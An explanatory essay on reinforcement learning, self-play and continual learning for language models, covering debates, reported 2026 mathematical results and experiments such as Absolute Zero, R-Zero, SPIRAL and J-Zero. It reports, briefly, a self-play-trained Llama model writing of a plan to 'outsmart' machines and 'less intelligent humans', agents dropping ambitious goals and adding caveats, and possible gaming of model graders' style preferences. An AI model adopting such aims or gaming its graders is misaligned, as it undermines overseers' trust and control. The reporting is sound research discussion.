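Patel replied that RL already adds what Sutton says is missing. Pretraining makes a model good enough to solve some problems some of the time, and RL then gives it a goal and rewards success. Sutton conceded that mathematics is different, because a system can have the goal of finding a proof, but he said the consequences of actions in the physical world have to be learned from experience. He also conceded that starting from human knowledge could work in principle, but objected that, historically, researchers who start that way become attached to it and then lose to those whose methods learn from experience alone.

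Silver and Sutton's own examples support Patel. They present DeepMind's AlphaProof, the first program to win a medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad, as an early sign of the era of experience. AlphaProof combined a pretrained language model with RL. It started from about 100,000 formal proofs by human mathematicians and then generated a hundred million more by working with a proof checker. Their other example, DeepSeek's work on reasoning, also applied RL to a pretrained model, so if these systems belong to the era of experience, language models can lead to it.

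RL on top of pretraining answers only part of Sutton's argument. It provides a goal and feedback during training, but normally not after release. Sutton thinks people become useful at work by learning about their own small part of the world, such as what a particular client likes, and that no developer can supply all of this in advance. He has since worked on continual learning with Khurram Javed, who appeared with him in Sequoia Capital's *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*. Learning on the job is also difficult in practice. *Echo* (2026) points out that an agent at work gathers a great deal of experience, but usually no program can check whether its actions achieved what the user wanted.

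### How much can a model learn from a pass or a fail?

The next objection concerns the amount of feedback. In information theory, the more surprising an outcome is, the more someone learns from it. An outcome with probability p carries −log₂ p bits, so a fair coin toss carries one bit. Suppose three words could come next in a sentence, with probabilities of 50%, 30% and 20%. A reader of the Dwarkesh Podcast site calculated that finding out which word came next gives 1.49 bits on average. Finding out only whether the most likely word was right gives one bit.

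In pretraining, the model finds out the correct token after each prediction. If the vocabulary had 100,000 equally likely tokens, each one would carry about 16.6 bits. A partly trained model can already guess much of the text, so it learns less from each token. *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (Ord, Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, 2025) puts the amount at about 3 bits per token for most of training.

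In RL with a pass-or-fail reward, the model finds out only which of two things happened. If it passes with probability p, the average information in one attempt is at most

H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

Patel uses this formula in an essay for the Dwarkesh Podcast. It gives a maximum of one bit when the model passes half the time, and much less when the model could have predicted the result.

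| Share of attempts that pass | Most information per attempt | Attempts needed for one bit |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1 bit | 1 |
| 10% | 0.47 bits | about 2 |
| 1% | 0.08 bits | about 12 |
| 0.1% | 0.01 bits | about 88 |

Suppose each attempt is 10,000 tokens long, roughly what DeepSeek's first reasoning model used on competition problems. At 3 bits per token, 10,000 tokens of pretraining text carry about 30,000 bits, while the attempt carries at most one. Ord thinks a million tokens is a reasonable guess for the longer tasks that agents were learning in 2025, which makes the ratio about three million to one. These are upper limits on what a model could learn, so the real difference may be smaller. Developers can raise the limit by giving partial credit for progress, but Ord doubts that a model could extract more than a few useful bits that way.

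Ord concludes that RL teaches narrow skills. Pretraining covered thousands of subjects that no developer had in mind, so a model that improved on one test usually improved on untested tasks too. DeepMind's early game-playing agents became superhuman at individual Atari games, but training on one game usually made it harder to learn another. Ord expects RL on language models to bring large gains on the tasks that companies choose and smaller gains elsewhere.

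*How Can LLM RL Work Despite Information Theoretic Inefficiency* (2026) gives the best reply. In practice, RL can take a model from barely managing a task to near-perfect performance in a few hundred or a few thousand training steps, and sometimes ten steps bring a strong gain. The essay argues that this is because the few bits RL provides are about exactly what the developer wants, whereas most of the bits in pretraining concern word choices that don't affect whether a task succeeds. Training a model to imitate its own successful solutions token by token gives it far more bits per solution, yet works less well than RL. If only the number of bits mattered, it should work much better.

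The same explanation implies that RL has limits, because a few well-aimed bits of feedback can adjust a model that nearly has a skill but cannot teach it a language from nothing. Companies therefore add "mid-training" on examples of agents at work, so that some attempts succeed once RL begins. The essay also agrees with Ord that RL makes abilities uneven, because it rewards only certain tasks. The limited feedback therefore gives little reason to think RL will stop working, but more reason to think developers will have to prepare and reward each kind of skill deliberately.

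### The mathematical results of 2026

The critics made these arguments in 2025, before AI systems built on language models settled three famous problems in the autumn of 2026. In September, OpenAI released a solution to the Navier–Stokes prize problem, which asks whether the equations of fluid flow can break down. The proof showed that the fluid's speed can become infinite under a smooth outside force. *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (Williams, 2026) reports that the mathematician Tristan Buckmaster and Levent Alpöge of Anthropic announced a stronger result in November.

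In October, OpenAI's AI refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, as the computer scientist Lance Fortnow described in *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026). The hypothesis concerned 3-SAT, the problem of finding true-or-false values that satisfy a long list of conditions. Most experts had believed the time needed to solve it must grow exponentially with the number of values. Anthropic published its own refutation and said an internal Claude model had found the core algorithm with no human input.

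On 20 November, Alpöge announced that he and Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859 that limits how far the number of primes can stray from a standard estimate. The proof is 17 million lines of Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. Independent mathematicians confirmed it the next day with several proof checkers. According to MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026), Alpöge guided the search from a simpler setting and credits Claude with a crucial suggestion late in the argument.

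These results are strong evidence against Sutton's claim that language models are the wrong place to start, because systems that began by imitating human text have now found theorems that nobody had written down. The results fit much better with the essay he wrote with Silver, in which they predicted such discoveries from systems that practise against a proof checker. The results also show that getting only one bit of feedback per attempt does not keep a model from surpassing human experts in the fields its developers choose.

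Sutskever's position is harder to test. His story of the two students suggests that a champion at contest problems would not make a good researcher, yet in mathematics the models went from contests to famous open problems in about two years. His talk of the approach petering out would lead most people to expect less progress than that. But he did predict continued improvement, and no company has yet made the hundredfold increase in scale that he was discussing. The proofs also do not show that models now learn efficiently, because the companies gave them enormous amounts of mathematical practice.

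The strongest reason for caution is that all three problems have a verifier. A company can run thousands of attempts and throw away the failures, because a program recognises the success. Mathematics also requires no experiments, which is why Sutton had already treated it as an exception. The Riemann proof shows the difference within a single project. Alpöge also tried to produce a version that people could read, and it grew to more than 250,000 pages. Romero (2026), in *AI Just Cracked the Hardest Problem in Mathematics. It Will Change Everything*, quotes his description of it as an "unreadable travesty of slop". Lean can check whether a proof is valid, but no program can check whether it helps a mathematician understand why the theorem is true. (A proof of that length might be hard for anyone to explain.)

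### Is the gap between checkable and open-ended work growing?

In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) see "a growing chasm" between AI's performance on verifiable tasks and on open-ended ones. They take the prospect of AI automating AI research seriously, but point out that most tests of it use automatically scored tasks, where progress has been fastest, and that real research also involves choosing hypotheses and recognising when an approach has failed.

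Their main evidence comes from *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026). The team took the central questions of two unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, and gave each one to an agent running Claude Opus 4.8. Each agent had six days, $3,000 of model use and extra computing for experiments. The researchers who wrote the papers then graded the agents' work as they would a conference submission.

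The agents did all the engineering without help. They also proposed directions close to those the human authors had taken, but dismissed them after tests on small or artificial datasets. Both agents gave up their most ambitious aims within ten hours and left more than half their budget for model use unspent. They had AI reviewers check their drafts dozens of times, and none of the reviews recommended acceptance. The agents responded by adding caveats instead of redesigning the research. The human authors rejected both papers, with overall scores of 2 and 1 out of 6.

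Two papers are a small sample, and the graders knew that an AI had written what they were reading. They may also have preferred their own approach to the question. But the AI reviewers had found many of the same faults, and a second run on one of the papers, with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, failed in nearly all the same ways. METR found a similar weakness when it asked models to design new AI evaluations, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Its staff considered none of the evaluations useful.

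Agents can sometimes complete long, messy projects. In an earlier experiment from the same research programme, reported in *Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities* (2026), an agent built a simple iPhone app and published it on Apple's App Store with only one avoidable human intervention. Publishing an app takes many steps, but it is clear when the job is done. Agents seem to have more trouble when they must judge whether the work is good enough.

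This is good evidence that a gap exists, but weaker evidence that the gap is growing, because that requires at least two measurements over time. Todd (2026), in *"Unverifiable" tasks won't stop AI progress*, argues that critics confuse being worse at something with improving slowly. One of his examples is a benchmark from the nonprofit Redwood Research in which models and experts rate more than a thousand conceptual arguments. If the trend since 2023 continues, models will match the experts in the first half of 2028. On a set of realistic legal tasks, GPT-5.4 completed none in March 2026, and GPT-6.2 completed about 16% by November. Todd accepts that research taste and creative writing may be improving more slowly than average, but he estimates the overall delay at only a couple of years. His benchmarks are limited as evidence about unverifiable tasks, because anything with a score is already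 partly verifiable, and because judging someone else's argument is easier than deciding what to investigate for six days.

The two sides may partly be describing the same facts. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares the task length that models' benchmark scores imply they can manage with what OpenAI and Google report from their own research work. At an 80% success rate, the benchmark-based figure is 33 times as long as OpenAI's and 41 times as long as Google's. Task length on METR's tests has recently doubled about every four months. At that pace, a 33-fold gap is about 20 months of progress, close to Todd's couple of years. At the seven-month doubling time that Ord cited in 2025, it would be nearly three years. If performance on real work always trailed benchmarks by 20 months, the gap in hours would keep growing even though the delay stayed the same.

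Naam thinks the delay is growing too, because OpenAI's internal figure rose much more slowly between June and October than the benchmark trend implies. His evidence covers only four months at one company. Kirgis and colleagues plan to repeat their experiment on more papers with newer models, including Anthropic's Opus 5 and Fable 5. That would show more directly whether agents are catching up at open-ended research.

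## Can AI systems teach themselves through self-play?

Self-play could ease the shortage of practice problems for reinforcement learning (RL), because more computation generates more problems and their difficulty can rise as the system improves. In board games, self-play was enough for systems to surpass every human player. In language, published experiments show gains, but on small models and usually for only a few rounds.

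### How AlphaZero learned chess

AlphaZero, which David Silver and colleagues at DeepMind described in 2017, learned chess, Go and shogi (Japanese chess) without studying any human games. It began with the rules and a neural network with random weights. For any position, the network outputs a probability p for each legal move and a forecast v of the result, from −1 for a certain loss to 1 for a certain win.

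Before each move, AlphaZero searches ahead with 800 simulations. Each simulation follows a line of play from the current position, favouring moves that the network rates highly, that did well in earlier simulations, or that few simulations have tried. When the line reaches a position new to the search, the network forecasts the result from there, and AlphaZero averages that forecast into the score of every move along the line. Good moves therefore get more simulations. The share of simulations each move received gives a new set of probabilities, π, which is usually better than the network's first guess because the search accounts for the opponent's replies.

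AlphaZero picks a move according to π, searches again for the other side, and continues until the game ends. The result z is 1 for a win, 0 for a draw and −1 for a loss. Every position in the game then becomes a training example, and AlphaZero adjusts the network's weights θ to reduce

(z − v)² − Σ π(a) log p(a) + c‖θ‖²

The term (z − v)² penalises a wrong forecast of the result. If the network forecast 0.2 and the player won (z = 1), this term adds 0.64 to the loss. The sum, taken over the legal moves a, penalises move probabilities that differ from those of the search. Suppose the network gave two moves 50% each, and the search then spent 600 simulations on one and 200 on the other. The sum adds 0.69, but would add only 0.56 if the network had given the moves 75% and 25%, matching the search. The last term penalises large weights, with a strength set by the constant c. After training, the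 network's first guesses are closer to what the search found, so the next search starts from better guesses and finds still better moves.

AlphaZero played 44 million games of chess against itself in nine hours, on thousands of specialised chips. In a 1,000-game match against Stockfish, a leading chess program, it won 155 games and lost six.

Chess suits this method unusually well. Its rules are exact, so the search can look ahead without error, and nobody can dispute who won. The opponent is also always equally strong, which makes each result as informative as a single result can be. A beginner who plays only grandmasters loses every game and learns almost nothing from the results. AlphaZero's search also gives it a target for every move, so it doesn't depend on one bit of feedback per game, the weakness that Ord saw in RL for language models.

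Even in games, self-play can leave gaps in a system's skill, because the system learns mainly about the situations its own play tends to create. In 2022 Tony Wang, Adam Gleave and colleagues trained an attacker that beat KataGo, a superhuman Go program trained largely by self-play, in more than 97% of games. The attacker was a weak player overall, but it exploited positions that KataGo had never learned to handle.

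### Absolute Zero: programming problems that Python can check

Self-play for a language model needs something to set the problems, judge the answers and keep the difficulty right, all of which self-play in a board game provides. *Absolute Zero* (Zhao, Wu and colleagues, 2025) had a single model write and solve programming problems, and used Python to check the answers.

Each problem comes from a program, an input, and the resulting output. For example, a program that sorts a list and returns the second item gives 5 for the list 5, 2, 9. The model may have to predict that output, find a list that would produce it, or write the program after seeing several lists and their outputs. As proposer, the model writes a program and an input, and Python runs the program to get the correct output. The system rejects programs that crash, use packages that could harm the computer, or give different results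 when run twice. The proposer also sees some earlier problems and an instruction to write something different. The team supplied only one program at the start, which returned its input unchanged.

The solver gets a reward of 1 for a correct answer. The proposer gets 1 − s, where s is the share of the solver's attempts that succeed, or 0 if none succeed. The proposer therefore gets the highest reward for problems that the solver only occasionally gets right. This produces an automatic curriculum, a sequence of tasks that gets harder as the solver improves.

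The team's main experiments used Qwen2.5-7B, a 7-billion-parameter model from the Chinese company Alibaba, and a version of it with extra training on code. They tested the models on standard programming and mathematics benchmarks and averaged the scores for the two subjects. Absolute Zero raised the code version's score from 40.2 to 50.4. The best comparison model, trained with RL on 57,000 problems collected by people, scored 48.6. But that model started from the plain Qwen2.5-7B, which Absolute Zero raised only to 46.8, so the top score is due as much to the starting model as to self-play. It is still impressive that training on problems the model wrote for itself came close to matching training on a large human collection, and that most of the improvement was in mathematics, which the model never practised directly.

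Larger models gained more, with increases of 5.7 points at 3 billion parameters, 10.2 at 7 billion and 13.2 at 14 billion. Learning to set problems contributed less than the design suggests. The plain 7B model rose from 39.8 to 46.8 with full training, and to 45.4 when the team trained only the solver and not the proposer. About 80% of the gain therefore came from practice on checked problems.

The "zero" in the name refers to data for the RL stage. The model had already learned what programming problems look like from pretraining on an enormous amount of human text and code. Human oversight is also necessary. While reasoning about a task, one Llama model trained this way wrote of a plan to "outsmart all these groups of intelligent machines and less intelligent humans". Zhao and colleagues call for more safety research on such systems, though a few odd passages from one model are weak evidence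 that self-play produces dangerous aims.

### R-Zero: letting the model vote on the answer

*R-Zero* (Huang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) uses no Python and trains two copies of a base model, one that has had only pretraining. One copy, the Challenger, writes mathematics questions, and the other, the Solver, answers them. The system has no answer key, so the Solver attempts each question ten times and its most common answer counts as correct. In each round, the Challenger trains first and then writes 8,000 questions. The Solver then trains on those for which three to seven of its ten answers match the most common one.

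The Challenger's reward is 1 − 2|a − ½|, where a is the share of answers that match the most common answer. Questions that resemble others in the same batch lose part of this reward. Before that penalty, the two systems give quite different rewards for the same percentages.

| Share of attempts that succeed (Absolute Zero) or agree (R-Zero) | Absolute Zero's reward | R-Zero's reward |
|---|---|---|
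| 10% | 0.90 | 0.20 |
| 25% | 0.75 | 0.50 |
| 50% | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| 75% | 0.25 | 0.50 |
| 100% | 0 | 0 |

A problem at 25% therefore gets a reward of 0.75 in Absolute Zero and 0.50 in R-Zero, but the 25% measures different things. In Absolute Zero it is the share of answers that are correct, and a rare success is valuable because Python has confirmed it. In R-Zero it is only the share that match the most common answer. Low agreement often means that the question is ambiguous or that the most common answer is wrong, so it makes sense to reward it less. Huang and colleagues also give a mathematical reason for aiming at 50%. If p is the chance of success, a lower bound on how far the Solver is from the best possible policy is proportional to p(1 − p), which is largest when p is one half.

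Qwen3-4B-Base's average score on seven mathematics benchmarks rose from 42.6 to 49.9 after three rounds. (The gain is given as 6.5 points in the paper's abstract but 7.4 in its main table.) With an untrained Challenger, the average reached only 45.0, so the trained Challenger's curriculum accounted for about two thirds of the 4B model's gain, compared with about one third for the 8B model.

### Learning from games and documents

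Another approach is to train models on real games and hope that the skills carry over to other tasks. In *SPIRAL*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2025) trained language models on noughts and crosses, three-card Kuhn poker, and a simple negotiation game. All three are zero-sum, so one player's gain is the other's loss. A single model plays both sides, writes out its reasoning before each move, and gets its reward when the game ends.

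One side of a game may have an advantage, so the system compares each result with that side's average in that game. Without this correction, the models stopped reasoning. Their explanations shrank from about 2,000 characters to almost nothing, and their scores on other reasoning tests fell.

SPIRAL gives the clearest evidence that language models benefit from training against an opponent of matched strength. A model trained against a fixed opponent, Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite, won none of its games at first and 62.5% by step 384, but its reasoning scores levelled off once it had found that opponent's weaknesses. In self-play, the model's win rate against a slightly older copy of itself stayed between 50% and 52%, and its reasoning kept improving. Self-play also beat imitation, with Qwen3-4B-Base averaging 44.5 on eight reasoning benchmarks after self-play, compared with 39.7 after training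 on 25,000 games played by a much larger model.

*SPICE* (Liu, Jin and colleagues, 2025) uses documents to give the problem-setter an advantage over the solver. One model again plays both roles. As Challenger, it receives a passage from a collection of 20,000 documents and writes a question with an answer taken from the passage. As Reasoner, it must answer without seeing the passage. The Challenger's reward is highest when half of the Reasoner's answers are right, and falls to about 0.82 when a quarter are right. This method works on any subject that people have written about, but the answer key can be wrong if the Challenger misreads the passage.

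SPICE's Challenger and Reasoner both improved during training. As the Challenger's questions got harder, a fixed Reasoner's success rate on them fell from 55% to 35%. The Reasoner's success rate on a fixed Challenger's questions rose from 55% to 85%. SPICE beat R-Zero and Absolute Zero on all four base models tested. It also beat a version in which a stronger 32-billion-parameter model wrote the questions.

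The table gives average scores before and after self-play. Each team chose its own benchmarks, so the gains in different columns are not directly comparable.

| Starting model | R-Zero, mathematics only | SPIRAL | SPICE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B-Base | 42.6 → 49.9 | 34.0 → 44.5 | 35.8 → 44.9 |
| Qwen3-8B-Base | 48.6 → 53.7 | 39.5 → 49.6 | 43.0 → 48.7 |
| OctoThinker-8B (a Llama model with further pretraining) | 36.4 → 38.5 | 25.8 → 33.8 | 20.5 → 32.4 |
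| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | – | 23.9 → 25.9 | – |

### Are these new abilities?

Gains of ten points from noughts and crosses and three-card poker are suspiciously large. The poker game, Kuhn poker, took Qwen3-4B-Base to 43.4 on its own, nearly as high as all three games together. A game that small cannot teach much mathematics. More plausibly, it teaches the model to use what it already knows, such as by working through cases one at a time. Liu and colleagues had GPT-4.1 look for such habits in the models' reasoning. Late in training, case-by-case analysis appeared in 72% of the games and 71% of the mathematics solutions. Expected-value calculations appeared in 78% of the games but only 28% of the solutions, which is reasonable because fewer mathematics problems need them.

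Other work on RL supports this explanation. Rulin Shao and colleagues found in 2025 that even random rewards raised one Qwen mathematics model's score by about 20 points, apparently because training strengthened useful behaviors from pretraining. Random rewards did little for Llama models. Yang Yue and colleagues found that RL made models more likely to solve a problem on the first attempt, but that the original models did as well or better when allowed many attempts.

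Most self-play experiments use Qwen models, so part of their success may come from abilities that are easy to bring out in Qwen. Absolute Zero raised Llama-3.1-8B by 3.2 points, less than the 4.5 points from RL on human-written problems. The best evidence against this explanation is that the OctoThinker models, which are derived from Llama, gained 8 to 12 points in SPIRAL and SPICE. However, their developers had pretrained them further to prepare them for RL.

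Bringing out a model's hidden abilities is useful, and an AI developer may not care where the higher scores come from. But this approach is limited because a model can run out of unused knowledge. For self-play to lead to AGI under either OpenAI's or Chollet's definition, it would have to keep producing abilities after that point, as it did in chess.

### Pretraining without any human data

Every language system described so far started with a pretrained model. In *Self-Play Pretraining with Zero Data*, Cowsik, Dolev and colleagues (2026) started with random weights and used no natural data, which makes their experiment a much cleaner test of whether self-play can create knowledge.

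They trained two networks together. The Generator writes short programs in a minimal programming language, and a simulated computer runs them. Each program outputs a sequence of bytes (numbers from 0 to 255), and the Learner is trained to predict each next byte, as a language model predicts the next token. The language is universal, which means the Generator can in principle search through every pattern a computer can produce. Every string of instructions runs without error, so the Generator doesn't have to learn syntax.

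The difficulty is knowing which programs are worth learning from. If the Generator got its reward for sequences that are hard to predict, it could simply output random bytes, which are as hard as possible and teach nothing. The team instead rewards sequences that continue what the Learner has recently been able to learn:

r = |⟨∇L(y), P ⊙ (θ_past − θ_now)⟩|

Here y is the program's output, and ∇L(y) is how the Learner's loss on y would change if each weight changed slightly. The difference θ_past − θ_now is how far each weight has moved since the halfway point of training so far, and P rescales each weight by the step size used in training. The angle brackets mean that the two lists are multiplied weight by weight and the results added up. The reward is large when the Learner can still improve on y and the improvement builds on what it has already learned. It is close to zero if the Learner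 has already mastered the pattern in y, because ∇L(y) is then close to zero, and it is small if y is noise, because ∇L(y) then points in a direction unrelated to past learning.

By training round 512, the Generator's programs had produced Fibonacci, geometric, quadratic and cubic sequences. The team also drew 164 million programs at random, and none produced any of these sequences. The Learner developed in-context learning. Given enough examples in its input, it could reverse a string or look up an entry in a new dictionary almost perfectly.

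In the main result, the Learner's loss on natural data that neither network had trained on (text, images, speech, music and DNA) fell as computation increased. It followed smooth curves of the form L = E + A/C^b, where C is computation, A is a constant and E is again the floor on loss. For text, b was 0.123, so ten times as much computation removes about 25% of the remaining gap between the loss and E. The studies that Cowsik and colleagues cite for ordinary pretraining imply 10% to 20% for text, and the Chinchilla law implies about 30%.

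The similar exponent shows how quickly loss approaches its floor, not how low the floor is. A group of four Learners with one million parameters each had a loss of 5.34 bits per byte on web text. Random guessing gives 8, and a fixed table of English character frequencies gives roughly 4.5 to 5, so the Learners predicted English slightly worse than the table would. Chinchilla's loss of 1.94 per token is about 0.7 bits per byte, if a token averages four bytes. Chinchilla was 70,000 times as large as each Learner, so model size explains part of the difference. Larger self-play models did better than 5.34, but all had fewer than 25 million parameters and remain very far from usable language models.

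To explain the curves, the team splits the data term of the Chinchilla law in two:

L = E + A/N^α + B/D_c^β + C/D_u^γ

N is again the number of parameters, and C here is a constant, not computation. D_u is the amount of universal structure in the training data, meaning patterns such as repetition, counting and nesting that appear in many kinds of data. D_c is the amount of contingent information, meaning facts that happen to be true of our world. Self-play can increase D_u for as long as the computation lasts, but it cannot teach a model contingent facts such as the French word for bread. Cowsik and colleagues therefore present their method as an addition to pretraining on natural data, not a replacement for it.

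In tests, a network first trained through self-play needed 320 million tokens of audio to finish training, compared with 496 million for a network that started from random weights. For images, the figures were 421 million and 588 million. The difference in loss between the networks had become small by the end of training, and the reductions in tokens don't account for the computation used for self-play.

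There are two more reasons for caution. First, the team used natural text and DNA to choose settings such as the learning rate, so a little information about natural data entered the process. Second, self-play did worse on text and code than a much simpler source of artificial data, random grammars designed to resemble the nested structure of language. A general search through all programs is attractive when nobody knows what structure to look for, but people already know a great deal about the structure of language. Self-play did better than the grammars on images, music and speech.

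### Why do the gains run out?

AlphaZero kept improving over hundreds of thousands of training steps, but R-Zero's 4B model peaked after three rounds of 15 Solver steps each, and its 0.6B model after one. Chu, Jeon and colleagues (*J-Zero*, 2026) ran R-Zero and a related system, G-Zero, and both peaked in the second round. In *V-Zero* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2026), a small model wrote questions about unlabelled images, and its average score rose from 43.2 to 43.9 in the first round, then slipped to 43.8 in the second. But in *MM-Zero* (2026), an 8-billion-parameter vision-language model was still improving in its fifth round.

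Wrong answers are a plausible cause. As R-Zero's questions got harder, the Solver's majority vote became less reliable. Gemini graded 71% of the voted answers as correct after the first round, 56% after the second, 49% after the third and 42% after the fourth. *Beyond Uncertainty* (2026) describes a related danger for systems that supervise themselves. A model can settle on a wrong answer so consistently that it has no way to detect the mistake, and its answers then agree more often while becoming less accurate.

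But wrong answers don't fully explain the decline. The 4B model's score was still rising when only half its answer key was right, whereas the 0.6B model's score began to fall when about 71% of its key was right. (The 4B model's improvement with a half-wrong key is another sign that training brings out existing ability.) Huang and colleagues suspect that training a model only on its own output makes that output less varied and exaggerates the model's biases.

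R-Zero tries to preserve variety by penalising repeated questions. When the team removed this penalty, the 4B model's mathematics average fell from 49.1 to 45.8. But the penalty only compares the wording of questions within one batch, so a Challenger can avoid it by changing the names and numbers in the same underlying problem, or by returning to an old type of question in a later round. In *R-Diverse* (2026), Gengsheng Li and colleagues call the result a "diversity illusion", in which the questions look varied but the Solver keeps practising the same few skills.

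A model with limited computation can learn something new from self-play even if it follows entirely from what the model already has, as AlphaZero did in chess. The rules of chess fit on a page and determine the best move in every position, but finding that move takes an enormous amount of calculation. Self-play does some of this calculation and stores the results in the network, where they are quick to use. This answers the more basic objection that closed self-play cannot add to what a model knows because the model writes its own questions and marks its own answers, with nothing coming from outside.

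Wei Liu and colleagues argue in a 2026 position paper that self-play improves a model only if the data it generates add information that the model can learn. This condition helps focus attention on where each system's corrections come from. In Absolute Zero, Python carries out calculations that the model would often get wrong. In SPICE, the documents contain facts that the model may not know. In SPIRAL, the rules decide who won, but the games are so small that the model soon has little left to discover.

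R-Zero has the weakest source of correction. A vote among ten attempts is usually more accurate than a single attempt, so the Solver can learn from it, much as AlphaZero's network learns from a search that improves on its first guess. But AlphaZero also learns from the final result of each game, which corrects the search when it is wrong. R-Zero has no equivalent of that result, so it will very likely stop improving sooner.

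This analysis suggests self-play should go furthest in fields with a strong verifier and an endless supply of hard problems. Formal mathematics is the best example. In STP, a 2025 system by Kefan Dong and Tengyu Ma, one role invents conjectures, another tries to prove them, and a proof checker verifies the proofs. Software is another example, since programs can test whether a fix works. The experiments described here used models with at most 14 billion parameters, so they provide little evidence of how far self-play could take a leading company's models in these fields.

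### Can self-play work without a verifier?

Essays, business advice and research plans have no answer key, so they are usually scored by a reward model, a network typically trained on examples of which answers people prefer. In *Language Self-Play* (2025), Jakub Kuba and colleagues at Meta had a 3-billion-parameter Llama model write instructions that it would answer badly and then learn to answer them better, with a fixed reward model as the judge. They also had the model score the quality of the exchanges, to stop the game from drifting into nonsense. On a test of instruction following, the resulting model did about as well as one trained by RL on human-written instructions.

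A fixed judge eventually limits progress. Once the solver's answers are too good for the judge to tell apart, the scores become uninformative or reward quirks unrelated to quality. *G-Zero* (2026) avoids using a judge. According to Chu and colleagues, its Challenger writes hints that the system uses to form pairs of better and worse answers, and the Solver learns directly from these pairs. In their tests, Qwen3-4B-Base's score on three open-ended benchmarks rose only from 9.6 to 10.9, a smaller gain than it made with R-Zero, which was designed for mathematics.

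J-Zero trains the judge along with the other two roles, the Solver and the Challenger. Training the judge requires pairs of answers where one is known to be better without relying on the judge's own opinion. J-Zero gets these pairs in two ways. First, the Solver and the Challenger answer the same question, and the Solver's answer counts as better because only the Solver has trained to answer well. Second, the Solver attempts a whole task at once and also does it in parts, and the combined answer from the parts counts as better.

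These assumptions are plausible but not always true. When the team asked Claude Opus 4.8 to compare the answers, it chose the combined answer only 21% of the time in the first round, so most of those labels were wrong. The figure passed 50% in the fourth round and later reached 70% to 80%. The labels that favoured the Solver over the Challenger were right 88% of the time at first but only about 66% by the end. J-Zero works partly because the first set of labels improves as the second gets worse.

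| Qwen3-4B-Base | Tasks with checkable answers | Open-ended tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 44.9 | 9.6 |
| G-Zero | 47.4 | 10.9 |
| R-Zero | 49.6 | 12.7 |
| J-Zero with a fixed judge | 52.7 | 16.4 |
| J-Zero | 54.4 | 20.8 |

J-Zero was still improving in its tenth and last round, long after the version with a fixed judge had levelled off, which supports the idea that the judge was the bottleneck. But J-Zero had an advantage over R-Zero and G-Zero in the comparison, because its judge started as an existing reward model with 8 billion parameters, twice the size of the model it was judging. That reward model had already learned from a large collection of preferences that people helped to select. Even when fixed, it accounted for about 60% of J-Zero's gain on open-ended tasks, so a good part of what the Solver learned came indirectly from people. The other 40% came from training the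 judge, which is J-Zero's own contribution.

Language models grade the open-ended benchmarks. J-Zero's largest gain, from 6.2 to 28.6, was on AlpacaEval, which tests everyday requests for writing, advice and planning. On the creative-writing part of a harder benchmark, its score rose from 0.9 to 2.2. Some of the improvement may come from writing in a style that model graders score highly, and only human readers could determine how much. The method of splitting up tasks also depends on good parts making a good whole. They often do in a business email or a travel plan, but this is much less likely in open-ended research, where agents have carried out the separate steps competently and still chosen the wrong direction.

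## Why do neural networks stop learning or forget?

Self-play gives a model new material to learn from, but it stops helping once the developer freezes the weights for release. Developers could keep training the model after release, but *Loss of plasticity in deep continual learning* (Dohare, Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues, 2024) explains why they rarely do. New data usually affect a trained network too much or too little, so developers commonly add a lot of new data by discarding the network and training another from scratch on the old and new data together. For a large language model, that can cost millions of dollars each time.

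Continued training can cause catastrophic forgetting, in which learning something new destroys old skills. It can also cause loss of plasticity, in which a network that has trained for a long time gets worse at learning anything new.

### How a new task overwrites an old one

In a simple example, a tiny network predicts the price of a café order by adding up the weights of the items in it. The network has one weight for coffee and one for cake, both starting at zero. In the first task, every order is a single coffee, which costs £2. Training moves the coffee weight to 2 and leaves the cake weight at 0.

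The second task has only orders for one coffee and one cake, which cost £5 together. The network predicts £2, which is £3 too low. Standard training changes each weight in proportion to its effect on the error, and here the two weights have the same effect, so each rises by 1.5. The network now predicts the correct price for the combined order but predicts £3.50 for a coffee alone. The second task has no orders for coffee alone, so training on it doesn't correct this mistake.

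The network could have done both tasks, since weights of 2 and 3 give the right price for both kinds of order. Training on a mixture of the two would have produced those weights. This is why forgetting causes little trouble in ordinary pretraining, where developers mix many subjects.

Researchers describe the problem as a balance between stability (keeping old skills) and plasticity (acquiring new ones). A frozen network is perfectly stable but cannot learn. The café network was plastic enough to learn the second task but not stable enough to keep the first.

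### Replay, penalties and separate parameters

The simplest remedy is replay, which mixes stored examples of old tasks into the new training data. A few of the old coffee orders would pull the coffee weight back towards 2. Replay requires storage and extra training, and Kirkpatrick, Pascanu and colleagues (2016) point out in *Overcoming catastrophic forgetting in neural networks* that the amount of stored and replayed data grows in proportion to the number of tasks. A developer may also have no right to keep the data, for example if it comes from customers' private documents.

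Kirkpatrick and colleagues, who worked at DeepMind, proposed a penalty instead. Their method, elastic weight consolidation (EWC), makes it costly to change the weights that mattered for the old task. When the network learns task B after task A, training minimises

L(θ) = L_B(θ) + Σ (λ/2) F_i (θ_i − θ*_A,i)²

L_B is the error on task B, θ_i is the current value of weight i, and θ*_A,i is its value at the end of task A. F_i measures how important the weight was for task A. It comes from the Fisher information, which approximates how sharply task A's error would rise if the weight moved. λ sets the balance between stability and plasticity, with higher values favouring stability. The penalty acts like a spring that pulls each weight back towards its old value, and the spring is stiffer for more important weights.

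In the café, F is large for coffee and zero for cake, because the cake weight had no effect on the first task. The coffee weight therefore stays at 2 while the cake weight rises to 3, and both orders get the right price. Equal springs on both weights would do worse. At one strength, for example, they give £2.75 for coffee and £0.75 for cake, which is wrong for both orders.

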